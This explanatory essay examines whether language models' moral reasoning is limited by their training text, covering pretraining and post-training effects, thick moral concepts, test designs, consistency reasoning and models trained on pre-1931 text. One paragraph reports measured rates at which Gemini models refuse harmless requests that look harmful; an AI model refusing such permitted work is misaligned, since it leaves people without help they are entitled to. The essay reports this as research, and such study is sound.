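# Whether language models' moral reasoning is bounded by their training data, and how to probe it

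## What the question asks and how a language model gets its moral vocabulary

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, and it learns nearly all of its abilities from existing text. People wrote most of that text in particular places and times, and a good deal of it praises, blames, excuses and advises. Researchers in machine learning, psychology and philosophy therefore ask how far a model's moral reasoning can go beyond its training text. They ask whether that text determines which moral concepts a model has, which of them it uses unprompted, which verdicts it gives and which courses of action it proposes. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) provides an extreme example of the dependence on training text. It compared how OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a model trained only on text from before 1931 judged twelve contested practices, including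 interracial marriage and contraception. The two models took opposite sides on ten.

Such a disagreement doesn't by itself show what caused it. The older model may lack a concept that the newer one has, or it may have the concept but give it less weight. Their developers may also have tuned the two models differently after the main training.

### From corpus to assistant

Developers train a language model on a body of text called its *corpus*. For large general models, the corpus is mostly web pages, along with books, scientific papers and computer code. In the first and largest stage of training, *pretraining*, the model receives a stretch of this text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to give the token that actually came next a higher probability. This process repeats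 over trillions of tokens.

During pretraining, a language model learns to use the word "cruel" by predicting text, without anyone telling it what the word means or that cruelty is bad. It predicts text about a cruel master or a cruel joke better if it has a good estimate of which acts writers call cruel and what they go on to say about them. It learns moral verdicts the same way, in the mixture in which people wrote them down. A model trained on writers from both sides of the capital punishment debate can continue an essay on either side. Pretraining produces a *base model*, which predicts text and is not yet an assistant. Given a question, it may answer it, add three more questions, or continue the text as if it were a forum thread.

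*Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant with a particular manner and values. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model on requests paired with good answers. In preference optimisation, they use pairs of answers, one marked as better, and train the model to shift probability towards the better one. Many developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a program or another model scores them. The training stages differ enormously in size. Olmo 3, whose developers publish its training data, went through about six trillion tokens in pretraining. For the post-training of its reasoning version, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) lists about 2.3 million example answers, 200,000 preference pairs and 105,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.

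Given those proportions, a model's moral words must come almost entirely from pretraining, but the same doesn't follow for its verdicts. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) saved copies of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models at intervals during post-training. They asked every copy 550 questions on eleven topics, including immigration and abortion, collected five answers to each question, and had GPT-4o classify the answers as supporting, neutral or opposing. They defined the model's "value" on a topic as the average probability of each stance.

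WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and a chatbot, and Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, are normally used to teach models to follow instructions. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on either one also changed its stance on immigration. With WildChat, the model became much more neutral. Its neutral share rose by 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, mostly within the first tenth of the training steps. With Alpaca, the same base model's neutral share rose by only 0.01, while its supportive share rose by 0.15. These shifts match the datasets, since 72.3 per cent of the relevant WildChat items were neutral and 67 per cent of the relevant Alpaca items were supportive.

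Preference optimisation on popular datasets had less effect. Bhatia and colleagues call the effect minimal, which fits their results on abortion, where no stance moved by more than 0.13, better than those on climate change, where one algorithm raised support by 0.27. They attribute the small effect to the data, since the preferred and rejected answers in a pair tend to differ in style and seldom in stance. When they built pairs that did differ in stance, one common algorithm moved the model a long way in the direction it already leaned but only partway in the other. These experiments show that fine-tuning can decide a verdict, but because they held the base model fixed, they don't measure how much of the starting point came from the corpus.

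Language models rarely refuse requests before post-training, since a text predictor has no rule against continuing a text. Refusals seem to emerge early in post-training. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* compared the released Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had received only supervised fine-tuning (SFT) after pretraining. Both sets refused harmless requests that look harmful at almost the same rate, and gave unsafe answers to harmful requests at almost the same rate. The paper warns against extending the finding to other model families.

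Many developers now add a stage called midtraining between pretraining and post-training. It uses a smaller and more carefully chosen body of text, and models can pick up values there too. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes training Gemini 3 Flash first on documents about Gemini having certain traits and then on chats in which it displays them. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) uses generated documents to instil beliefs about values. The paper justifies acting this early by citing Ji and colleagues (2025), who found that further fine-tuning quickly erased behaviour learned in fine-tuning, while behaviour learned in pretraining was far more robust. So a recent model's training text includes documents created to give it values, along with what people happened to write.

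### Concepts and the words for them

A moral concept is a way of classifying acts, people or situations that bears on how one should judge them, whether or not a single word names it. English has no everyday noun for a manager who presents a junior's work as his own, but English speakers recognise the type and think worse of him. People can also apply a moral word accurately while rejecting the values that give it force, as when an atheist identifies what believers would call blasphemous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* separates terms, which are bits of language, from concepts, which can serve as the meanings of terms. Searching a language model's training corpus for a word therefore cannot establish whether the corpus contains the materials for the concept.

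Moral terms such as "cruel", "courageous" and "selfish" both evaluate an act and describe it, whereas "wrong" and "good" convey little about what kind of act it was. A selfish act, for example, is bad in some way, but it must also involve a person putting herself ahead of others. The British philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), called these *thick* concepts and described them as both "action-guiding" and "guided by the world". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, he adapted the label from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, whose "thick descriptions" set out the layers of meaning that an act has within a culture. Thick concepts can themselves depend on a culture. "Chaste" belongs to a particular sexual morality and "noble" to a culture of honour, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that some societies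 might have no concept of courage at all. If a corpus limits a model's moral concepts, the limit is most likely to appear in thick concepts, because almost any body of human writing will contain some equivalent of "good" and "bad".

Philosophers disagree over whether the descriptive and evaluative parts of a thick concept such as "lewd" can be separated, and the answer affects what a test of a language model can show. If they can, some purely descriptive condition picks out exactly the acts that people call lewd, and an outsider could learn to sort acts as insiders do without understanding why they disapprove. John McDowell argued that no outsider could do this, because applying the word to new cases as insiders would requires some understanding of the evaluation. He concluded that no such descriptive condition need exist. A language model learns to use "lewd" from text alone, with no upbringing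 in the morality behind it. If McDowell is right, a model that applies the word correctly to unfamiliar cases must have some understanding of its evaluative point. Otherwise, correct sorting shows only that the model has learned a pattern, and its understanding of the evaluation needs a separate test.

People, too, can lack a concept for something they experience. The psychiatrist and anthropologist Robert Levy, who spent 26 months studying communities in the Society Islands, coined the word *hypocognition* for this in *Tahitians* (1973). Levy reported that Tahitians had no words for sorrow or guilt, and that people who had suffered a loss said they felt sick or strange. On his account, they felt something but had no developed concept for it, so they took it for an illness.

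Miranda Fricker, another British philosopher, added a moral and political side in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). Her term *hermeneutical injustice* covers cases in which a gap in a society's shared means of interpretation unfairly makes it harder for some people to make sense of their own experience. The central example is sexual harassment before it had a name. Carmita Wood, an administrative assistant at Cornell University in the 1970s, put up with repeated sexual gestures and remarks from her supervisor, asked for a transfer, failed to get one, and resigned. When she claimed unemployment benefit, she could not say what had driven her out, so she gave "personal reasons" and lost the claim. Her supervisor also lacked the concept, but this did not disadvantage him.

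The concept took shape when women compared experiences. In a 1974 discussion connected with a Cornell course on women and work, the instructor, Lin Farley, noticed that every woman present had left or lost a job because of how men behaved towards her. Wood's case inspired a campaign group, Working Women United, founded in 1975. The group's early definition of sexual harassment, "the treatment of women workers as sexual objects", did not specify which conduct counted, so the women had the term and a sense of its purpose well before they had settled exactly what it covered.

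A gap of this kind is likely to affect what a corpus contains. Yakura and colleagues point out that surviving text over-represents literate and well-connected groups. People with no words for an experience will also have written less about it. Still, novels, letters and court records from before 1970 describe plenty of employers who pester their typists. A model trained on them would have seen many examples of this conduct but no name for it, and experiments would have to test whether it could form the concept from the examples alone.

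### Four meanings of "bounded"

The claim that training data limits a model's moral reasoning can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

- *Missing concept*: the model cannot draw the distinction even when someone helps it.
- *Unused concept*: the model can apply the concept when prompted but does not bring it up itself.
- *Inherited verdict*: the model has the concepts but judges as the bulk of its corpus does.
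- *Narrow option set*: the model proposes only a small part of the courses of action open in a situation.

A model trained on English text from before 1970 might be told about a typist whose employer keeps finding reasons to touch her. She has asked to move to another office, the firm has refused, and she now feels ill every morning.

To test for a missing concept, an experimenter would describe the class in words the corpus does contain (unwelcome sexual attention from someone with power over one's job), sort a few examples, and ask the model to sort new ones. The new cases should include near misses, such as an employer who bullies everybody and two clerks who are courting by mutual choice. If the model keeps grouping the courting clerks with the typist however many examples it gets, that is evidence for a missing concept, provided it can handle equally subtle distinctions that its corpus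 covers well. Without that check, the failure may only show that the model is weak. Reliable sorting is evidence against a missing concept. The examples may have taught the model the distinction on the spot, but if it can learn the distinction from six examples, its corpus has not put that distinction out of reach.

One way to test whether a model has a moral concept but fails to use it is to present a case without pointing to the concept. The experimenter buries an employer's conduct among details about wages, the journey to work and a sick mother, and asks what is wrong. If the model recommends rest and a doctor, but agrees that the employer is abusing his position and explains why when asked, it had the concept and didn't use it. If it raises the employer's conduct unprompted about as often as human readers do, it doesn't have this limit. There is evidence that the limit is real. *Language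 Model Moral Competence*, a research review from MINT Lab, describes a study by Kilov and colleagues (2025) that first used standard ethical vignettes, on which GPT-4o beat non-expert people on four of five measures. The researchers then wrote new scenarios that hid the morally relevant features among irrelevant ones and avoided loaded language, and several models did significantly worse than people. Newer models have since replaced those, but the design is still good because it removes the hints found in the wording of ordinary test questions.

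If a model's verdict is inherited, its answer can take in every detail of the case and still say that a sensible girl laughs it off. Agreement with the corpus proves little by itself, since an independent thinker would also agree with most writers that murder is wrong. Researchers would have stronger evidence of inheritance if they trained otherwise identical models on corpora with different proportions of the two opinions and the verdict changed with the proportions. They could also test cases where the majority opinion conflicts with a principle that the same writers profess, such as that nobody should have to grant favours to earn a living. If a model's verdicts repeatedly followed the principle, with no later training to push them that way, that would be evidence against inheritance.

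The narrow option set concerns what the typist could do. If asked fifty times, the model might suggest only that she endure it, speak to him politely, tell her husband or resign. Wood and the women around her found other options. They compared notes, organised, contested the official reason for leaving and gave the conduct a name. The case for a narrow option set is strongest if the model never proposes such options but rates them as sensible when someone else lists them. The case fails if the model's suggestions are as varied as those of a diverse group of people. A narrow option set can also result from an unused concept, because a model that has classed the trouble as nerves has no reason to suggest organising.

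None of these tests asks the model which moral concepts it has, because a model's self-reports are an unreliable guide to that.

### When the limit comes from post-training

Each of these limits can also arise after pretraining, and it looks the same in the model's responses. A model that declines to discuss the typist's employer may seem to lack the concept. A model that is carefully neutral about the case may seem to have learned its caution from most of the writers in its corpus, when it actually came from a fine-tuning set, as it did for the Llama model trained on WildChat.

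The effects of later training most resemble those of limited pretraining data when they narrow a model's answers. Karouzos and colleagues followed Olmo 3 from the base model through each later stage. They drew sixteen answers to every prompt on fifteen tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. On a scale where 0 means identical, the average distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the finished reasoning version and 0.11 in the ordinary chat version. Variety of wording held steady or increased, so the finished models were largely rephrasing the same content. Some of the reasoning version's steepest losses came on questions about contested values. On PRISM, a set of such questions from people in many countries, it lost 78 per cent of the base model's variety in meaning. Someone who saw only the finished model might wrongly conclude that its pretraining data held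 little more than one view, even though the base model gave much more varied answers after the same pretraining.

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) reports the same pattern in stories. In its experiment, released base models and their instruction-tuned versions both continued from "Once upon a time". The tuned versions' stories had a substantially smaller range of meanings, even when the prompt asked for several different stories at once.

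However, a model's answers can become less varied without its moral views becoming narrower. On tasks with checkable answers, some of the variety Olmo 3 lost was error, but moral questions have no answer key for separating errors from other lost answers. On PRISM, the reasoning version's answers still contradicted one another on an automatic measure of logical consistency, and Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether this reflected a real range of stances or incoherence. Training after the base stage does not always narrow a model, either. Versions of Olmo 3 that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93 per cent of the variety on average. The researchers attributed the reasoning version's sharp early drop to its fine-tuning data, which came from just two other models.

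One control is to put the same moral question to a base model and its post-trained version. If the range of answers is narrow only in the post-trained version, the corpus is not the cause. If the range is already narrow in the base model, the corpus may well be the cause, though a base model can also do badly because it continues the prompt instead of answering it.

Even with this control, the two sources are not fully separate, because pretraining corpora also influence post-training data. The two models that taught Olmo 3's reasoning version were themselves pretrained. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) write in *Introducing talkie* that today's models are all closely related, since each learned from the web either directly or through text that another model generated. Their model, talkie, is the pre-1931 model in the comparison with GPT-5.5, and they tried to keep modern influence out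 of its post-training as well. They built its first fine-tuning examples from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and similar books. But they also needed a judge to score its answers, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a modern model made by Anthropic. They concede that this inevitably made talkie's behaviour anachronistic. An earlier, smaller version came out of post-training "speaking in listicles", the numbered lists of web journalism.

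## Arguments for and against a limit set by the training data

### Imitation and the majority view

One argument for a limit starts from how pretraining works. A base model scores better the closer its predictions come to the real frequencies in its text, so it should produce common views more often than rare ones. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, put forward a well-known version of this argument when GPT-3 was new. It has two premises and a conclusion:

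1. Pretraining makes a model reproduce the distribution of its text.
2. Text from the web over-represents dominant views.
3. So a model trained on web text favours dominant views.

Most of their evidence concerned the second premise. They traced text from its writers to the finished corpus and found that each step favoured people who were already well represented. GPT-2's developers, for example, collected its training text by following links from Reddit. In a 2016 survey, 67 per cent of Reddit's American users were men and 64 per cent were between 18 and 29. Older people had written in depth about age discrimination on their own blogs, but few sites linked to those blogs, so a web crawler was less likely to find them. Another corpus excluded every page that contained any of about 400 mostly sexual words. This kept out pornography, but Bender and colleagues expected it also to weaken the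 influence of sites built by and for LGBTQ people, who use some of those words about themselves. They also warned of "value-lock", in which a model keeps the moral understanding of its training date after social movements have changed society's. The ProgressGym project has since studied this danger with models trained on historical text.

The first premise is the weak point because a model's predictions depend on the preceding text, so a base model can continue an essay on either side of a debate. If it followed the opening lines of a dissenting pamphlet with the majority view, it would predict the pamphlet badly, and pretraining would correct it. To predict well, a model must learn what dissenters write as well as what most people write. The conclusion may still hold for the verdict a model gives when nothing in the prompt favors a different one, but it doesn't hold for all the verdicts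 the model can give.

*Moral Mimicry* (Simmons, 2022) tested this on models of the GPT-3 generation. Simmons gave the models 3,000 moral scenarios, assigned them a liberal or conservative identity, and had them justify approval or disapproval. He counted words associated with care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. According to a theory in moral psychology, American liberals rely mainly on the first two, while conservatives draw on all five more evenly. Of the 60 comparisons, which covered four models, five values and three word lists, 49 went the way the theory predicts, and the other 11 differences were all smaller than one percentage point. One of the models, OPT-30B, was a base model, so it must have picked up both moral vocabularies from a single corpus. But word counts can't distinguish a fair rendering of conservative morality from a caricature.

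This reply only covers views that somebody wrote down in enough detail to learn from. Bender and colleagues point out that a corpus will miss poorly documented movements altogether. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, the historian Christopher Brown argued that people in many civilisations questioned slavery, and that slaves periodically attacked it, but that nobody sustained a successful moral campaign against it until the British abolitionists of the 1700s. So a corpus from an earlier slave society might contain scattered doubts about slavery but hardly any developed argument against it.

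### Transmission and innovation

The psychologist Alison Gopnik and her collaborators have a different argument, which would apply even to a perfectly balanced corpus. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Imitation versus Innovation*, compare large models to writing, print and libraries. They call all of these *cultural technologies*, meaning tools that help people pass on what other people already know. Passing something on only requires a faithful copy, whether or not the content is true. Finding something out requires an idea that the world can prove wrong. The argument runs as follows:

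1. New knowledge comes from testing ideas against the world and revising them.
2. A language model learns only from records of what people have already thought.
3. So it can transmit and rearrange knowledge but cannot add to it.

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, extend the contrast to morality. They argue that individual people can create new beliefs and values, which cultural technologies then spread. They also argue that because developers fit a model to be accurate on average, it tends to be most accurate on situations that are common in its data and least accurate on those that are rare or new.

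Yiu and colleagues supported the argument with two kinds of experiment. In one problem from the first kind, people had to hold a hot cup of coffee without a cardboard sleeve, and could choose a coffee lid, a plant pot or a succulent. The pot would work and the lid wouldn't, although the lid is more closely associated with coffee. Across a set of such problems, children aged three to seven picked the object that worked 85 per cent of the time and adults 96 per cent. GPT-3.5, an early Claude and three other models were nearly as good as people at saying which objects go together, but much worse at choosing the one that would work. The second kind used a machine that lights up when certain blocks are placed on it. Four-year-olds worked out the rule by trying blocks, but language models that received the children's observations in words struggled to infer it.

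These results come from models of 2022 and 2023, and the researchers included the word "yet" in their title. Reinforcement learning has since weakened the second premise, because it gives a model information that nobody wrote down, namely which of its own attempts worked. The first premise does not account for discoveries that sometimes come from thinking through what is already known. Farrell and colleagues partly allow for this when they write that large models might find patterns across human knowledge that no individual could see. According to Big Think's *Young children trounce large language models in a simple problem-solving task*, Gopnik thought the models lacked "embodied active, curious intervention and experimentation on the real world". If every kind of innovation required this, a system without a body should not be able to discover anything.

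### What the mathematical results refute

AI systems discovered a great deal of mathematics in 2026. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. One of the 32 was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved on 20 November, working with the company's internal Claude models. In October OpenAI had released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had put to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that only 21 per cent of these results were counterexamples, so most of the work went beyond finding a single case that disproves a conjecture.

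No training corpus contained these proofs, so the general claim that a language model can't go beyond its text is false. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls earlier results of the same year an "existence proof" that AI can contribute to research mathematics. In some of the new proofs, we can also see where the novelty came from. Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), has a favourite trick of replacing a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. He found it, along with two papers that build on it, in OpenAI's "deeply creative" solutions to two unrelated problems. The trick was in the literature, but nobody had thought to use it on these problems. A defender of the transmission argument could call this rearrangement, but it produced theorems that nobody had known, so rearranging old ideas can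 add to knowledge.

Two features of mathematics helped. Mathematicians can combine its concepts freely and apply them in new areas, and they can check the results without relying on anyone's opinion. Of OpenAI's 372 results, 42 per cent came with a complete certificate in Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones. Within four days of the release, three proofs had been withdrawn and fourteen others had needed repairs. People who disagree about almost everything else can agree that a proof has a gap. Ethical concepts can clearly be combined and extended to some degree, but it is much less clear whether ethics has a comparable way to check the results.

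### Stretching moral concepts to new cases

The argument against a limit on concepts is that people can combine a modest stock of concepts into indefinitely many others and apply them to situations no writer has described. If a language model can do this too, it can use more moral concepts than its corpus has names for. For example, a corpus from 1900 contains nothing about the sale of genetic data, but it does cover doctors' confidences, family secrets and disputes over property. A reader who put these together could object that a man who sells his own genetic data also sells his brother's.

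Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, doubt that models make this kind of leap in morality. They argue that a model learns which texts resemble each other, but cases that raise the same moral issue may not. In one of their datasets, "Kicking a kid out of his birthday party" and "Not telling my mom I smoke weed" both carry the label of authority. They trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to assign such labels. It labelled its training examples far more accurately than new ones. As they enlarged the training set to 210,000 examples, its accuracy on new cases rose slightly on one dataset and not at all on the other. On a comparison task, telling positive from negative sentiment, accuracy approached 100 per cent.

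This is a difficulty for small models that learn morality from labelled examples, but it is weak evidence about whether a current model can extend a concept by reasoning about it. The labels may also cause some of the difficulty, since many people would classify the secret about the weed as a matter of honesty.

Human moral innovators also learned their concepts from the culture they criticised. In 1792 Mary Wollstonecraft dedicated *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* to Talleyrand, a French politician whose plan for national education left most girls to be taught at home. She challenged him to show that women lack reason, or else admit that excluding them from the rights of man was inconsistent. Reason and the rights of man were stock terms of the revolution that Talleyrand served, and Wollstonecraft applied them to women, whom most of its leaders had left out. Her example shows that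 learning one's concepts from a culture doesn't by itself prevent moral innovation.

An obvious objection is that Wollstonecraft drew on experience as well as books. She had worked as a lady's companion, a schoolteacher and a governess, and knew firsthand what dependence did to women. The strength of this objection depends on what role experience plays in such arguments.

### Treating like cases alike

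Wollstonecraft's challenge is an example of what the philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar call *consistency reasoning*. A person judges two cases differently, then notices that they are alike in every respect he considers morally relevant. He looks for a difference that would justify judging them differently. If he can't find one, he has to live with the inconsistency or give up the judgement that is harder to defend.

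*Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress*, by Kumar and May, uses meat to illustrate how people can reason from one moral case to another without having to accept a general theory of ethics. Many people think it wrong to support a system that treats dogs cruelly, yet they buy pork from factory farms. If a friend points out the similarity, they might answer that dogs are intelligent, and the friend can reply that pigs are just as intelligent.

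Peter Singer's *The Expanding Circle* (1981) describes a related process that does rely on a general principle. Singer holds that human concern for others began with relatives and neighbours, for evolutionary reasons. But people who live together have to justify their conduct to each other, and "it benefits me" won't persuade anyone else, so they need reasons that a disinterested member of the group could accept. Once they ask this of each other, they can ask it of the group as a whole, since "it benefits us" won't persuade outsiders either. Singer argues that this reasoning extends moral concern from the tribe to the nation, then to all human beings and finally to every animal that can suffer.

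Neither process requires a body. If the writers in a corpus condemn cruelty to dogs and also describe the abilities of pigs, the corpus contains the premises for a conclusion about pigs that most of those writers would reject. A model that drew this conclusion would have departed from a common moral view in its training data using only premises from that data.

One difficulty is that consistency doesn't determine which judgement to revise. Someone who accepts that dogs and pigs are alike could decide that cruelty to dogs is fine. Singer's principle provides a way to choose, but a person can reject the principle without contradicting himself.

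The second difficulty is the lack of evidence that people change their minds this way on any scale. In *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, Rehren and Blunden (2024) examine the experiments that Campbell and Kumar cite. These use trolley problems, in which one can save five people from a runaway trolley by diverting it so that it kills one person, or by pushing someone into its path. In the best-known study, people judged diverting the trolley about half a point more harshly on a seven-point scale if they had considered the pushing case first. Campbell and Kumar attribute this to a desire for consistency. Rehren and Blunden reply that other explanations fit as well, and that the shift is much smaller than giving up a belief in slavery. They conclude that nobody knows whether moral reasoning causes moral progress.

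Their conclusion is about whole populations, so a model could still reach a new verdict by consistency reasoning even if such reasoning has rarely changed public opinion. The problem of direction is more serious. Kumar and Campbell answer that consistency reasoning tends towards inclusion when people have accurate beliefs about the group in question and about how others treat it, but a model would presumably get those beliefs from its training data.

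### Where experience and conflict come in

Kumar and May's account of the gay rights movement shows how much moral reasoning can depend on new information. Many straight people discovered that a friend or relative they already admired was gay. They reasoned that if there was nothing wrong with this person, there was probably nothing wrong with gay strangers either. The inference is simple, and their views changed mainly because of what they had learned. In the middle of the twentieth century, most gay people had good reason to hide, and much of what was in print about them came from doctors, clergymen and the police. A model trained on that text could consistently treat like cases alike and still reach the wrong verdict, because its training data misdescribed one of the cases. It might find conflicting evidence in novels and letters, but it couldn't gather new evidence by meeting gay people.

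What witnesses know does enter the written record once they write it down. The Quaker Benjamin Lay saw how planters treated slaves while he kept a shop in Barbados, and later denounced slave-owning in print. Olaudah Equiano published an account of his own enslavement in 1789. Readers who had never left London could then use what both men knew. A limit of this kind depends on the date of the corpus and on who was able to publish, and it changes as the record grows.

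Moral learning through conflict is harder to replace with reading. The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who has studied the abolition of slavery as a case of moral learning, argues that in the United States, philosophical arguments such as appeals to the Golden Rule did little to overcome biases that racism and inequality had entrenched (Anderson 2015). She puts more weight on *experiments in living*, in which people try out a new social arrangement and find out what is wrong with it. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson 2014) describes how Haiti, Jamaica and the United States experimented with systems of free labour after emancipation, and how freed people fought over the terms. Many former slaves wanted land of their own and no overseer, while planters tended to think that freedom meant working on the same estates for a wage. Their disputes helped shape what people came to understand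 by freedom.

Kumar and May reply that a working alternative is itself a kind of reason, since it removes the objection that things can't be otherwise. They also discuss the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's observation that the arguments against duelling, slavery and footbinding were well known long before those practices ended. Appiah uses it to question the power of argument, but for language models it is encouraging. It suggests that anyone who read the arguments could already have concluded that the practices were wrong, and that conflict mostly brought everyone else to accept this. A model doesn't need a campaign to reach that conclusion.

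In other cases, conflict supplied part of the content. Nobody could have learned from the books of 1830 which working arrangements freed people would regard as freedom, because they had not yet had the choice. The women who met at Cornell in 1974 pooled experiences that most of them had never told anyone, let alone published. A model trained on earlier text could still have proposed the concept of sexual harassment, or guessed that wage labour under the old overseer would not feel like freedom, but without hearing from the people involved, there would have been little reason to prefer that guess to its others. Developers can reduce this handicap by letting a model put questions to people, but the missing evidence then comes from those people rather than the corpus.

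### Ethics without a proof checker

The mathematical results show that models can produce new ideas of high quality. They don't show that a model could pick out the good ones among its new moral ideas, because in mathematics a checker can identify which proofs are valid. A system can try thousands of proofs and keep the one that passes, but it would have no comparable way to sort thousands of unfamiliar moral claims.

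Checking moral judgements for consistency can expose pairs that don't fit together, and a program could search for such pairs much more thoroughly than a person could. But many incompatible moralities are each consistent. For example, an egoist can consistently care only about his own interests if he grants that everyone else may do the same. Checking facts also helps, since a good deal of moral error has depended on false beliefs about what women can learn or what animals can feel. Neither check will settle a dispute between people who agree on the facts and each hold consistent principles.

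Developers usually rely on human judgement to grade a model's moral answers, or on another model trained to imitate that judgement. This works well for catching mistakes that the judges can recognise, but it also penalises correct verdicts that they reject. If eighteenth-century planters had graded a model's answers about slavery, training would have removed any abolitionist conclusion the model had reached. The limit would then have come from the graders, however varied the corpus was.

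In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, Anderson (2023) asks how anyone can tell that a change in norms was an improvement without assuming that present norms are correct. She proposes judging the process that produced the change. If people arrived at it by correcting biases, or by trying an arrangement and learning from the results, that is a reason to trust the outcome. One could apply the same standard to a model's novel verdict by checking whether it holds up when the people affected get a say and when the model has to judge the case without knowing which side is which. This test is slower and less certain than checking a proof in Lean, and verdicts that rest on biases everyone shares could still pass it.

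### What would count as a moral discovery

How closely ethics could resemble mathematics also depends on *metaethics*, which asks what moral claims are about and whether any of them are true. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. On this view, slavery was wrong in ancient Athens even though few people there thought so, and abolitionists discovered something that was already true. An entire corpus could therefore be wrong about a moral question, just as an entire corpus was once wrong about the motion of the earth.

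Realists disagree about how people come to know such truths. Some think careful reflection is enough to grasp the basic ones. If they are right, ethics is fairly close to mathematics, and a model trained on text has no obvious handicap beyond the lack of a checker for its answers. Others think moral facts are facts about the natural world, such as what makes lives go well. If so, a model would need good evidence about people's lives, and gaps in its training data would matter more.

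Anti-realists deny that there are moral truths independent of what people think or care about, and they disagree about what a moral discovery could be. Constructivists, whom philosophers usually count as anti-realists, hold that moral truths follow from commitments that people already have, or would have if they reasoned well, so a discovery means working out what those commitments imply. People reveal their commitments in what they write, so a corpus would be excellent evidence, and the method would be mostly consistency reasoning. But the results could depend on whose commitments the reasoning starts from, so models trained on the writings of two societies might correctly reach different answers. Expressivists hold that a moral claim expresses an attitude, such as disapproval, and that a moral advance is a change of attitude that people stand by after reflection. Error theorists think that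 all moral claims are false, so on their view a model could invent a new morality but couldn't discover one.

Researchers can study much about models without settling this dispute. On any of these views, it is a matter of fact whether a model can draw a distinction, whether it brings up the distinction unprompted, how many courses of action it proposes, and whether its verdict departs from the majority view in its corpus. The dispute matters when someone claims that the departure is an improvement. Kumar and May avoid the problem by relying on cases of progress that nearly everyone accepts, such as the decline of prejudice. That is reasonable for judging the past, and it would let researchers test whether a model trained on old text can anticipate later moral views. But it doesn't help them evaluate a current model's verdict when almost every living reader rejects it.

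## Models trained only on old text

Researchers can pretrain a *historical-text model* only on text from before a chosen date, then test whether it gives the moral judgments of its period, whether it ever reaches a later one, and how much help it needs to get there. They can check its answers against later opinion because moral opinion has changed a great deal since 1930 and the changes are on public record. Current models can't take this test, because nobody knows the moral opinions of 2120 and the models' training data already includes how past disputes ended. If a current model approves of married women taking jobs, it may have worked this out, but its training data also contains many statements of that view.

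### Telling a current model to play the past

Telling a current model that the year is 1913 costs far less than training a model from scratch. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) tested this approach with GPT-4o in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* They gave it passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, told it the date and asked it to continue in the same style. They then dated the results with another model they had trained to estimate when a passage was written. The estimates for GPT-4o's text peaked in the twenty-first century, and showing it twenty examples instead of one didn't help. They had also trained a small model, GPT-1914, only on books from 1880 to 1914. It wrote less coherently, but the estimated dates for its text matched those for real period prose almost exactly.

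In a second experiment, on content, the researchers chose 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently. These included beri-beri, which writers of the time often blamed on a fungus, and places outside Europe, about which they tended to make racial generalisations. Expert readers found 64 per cent of GPT-4o's answers plausible for 1914. Some answers revealed their modern origin by remarking that a fact was not yet known in 1914. The readers found plausibility hard to judge, partly because they had to decide "How ethnocentric is ethnocentric enough to be plausible for 1914?" So the researchers instead showed readers four unlabelled answers and asked them to pick the one from a real period book. They picked the real one 56 per cent of the time and GPT-4o's 10 per cent.

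GPT-4o dates from 2024, and models have since become better at imitation. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 866 questions drawn from 187 texts, nearly all written between 1831 and 1930. Commercial models now write better free-form answers to these questions than models trained on historical text do, although no model is fully convincing.

Better role-play doesn't solve the problem, though. Prompts that tell a model to ignore everything after a certain date work worst when the later knowledge is relevant to the answer but isn't what the question asks for (Gao et al., 2025, cited in Yakura et al.). Moral questions are often like this. A current model asked about compulsory sterilisation as of 1925 can leave out the Nazi programme and still give an answer shaped by knowing about it. Even a flawless imitation would show only that the model can describe the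 morality of 1925, not what it could have worked out without reading anything later.

### Retraining modern models on old books

Two earlier projects changed the model itself instead of only prompting it. ProgressGym (Qiu and colleagues, 2024) further trained Llama 3 models on text from each of nine centuries, the thirteenth to the twenty-first, producing eighteen historical models. The project was motivated by concern about *value lock-in*. People increasingly form their opinions with help from AI systems, which learn from what people write, so a mistaken moral belief that is common today could be reinforced and become harder to dislodge. If a chatbot with the values of 1930 had been advising millions of people ever since, the campaigns that changed those values might have had a harder time.

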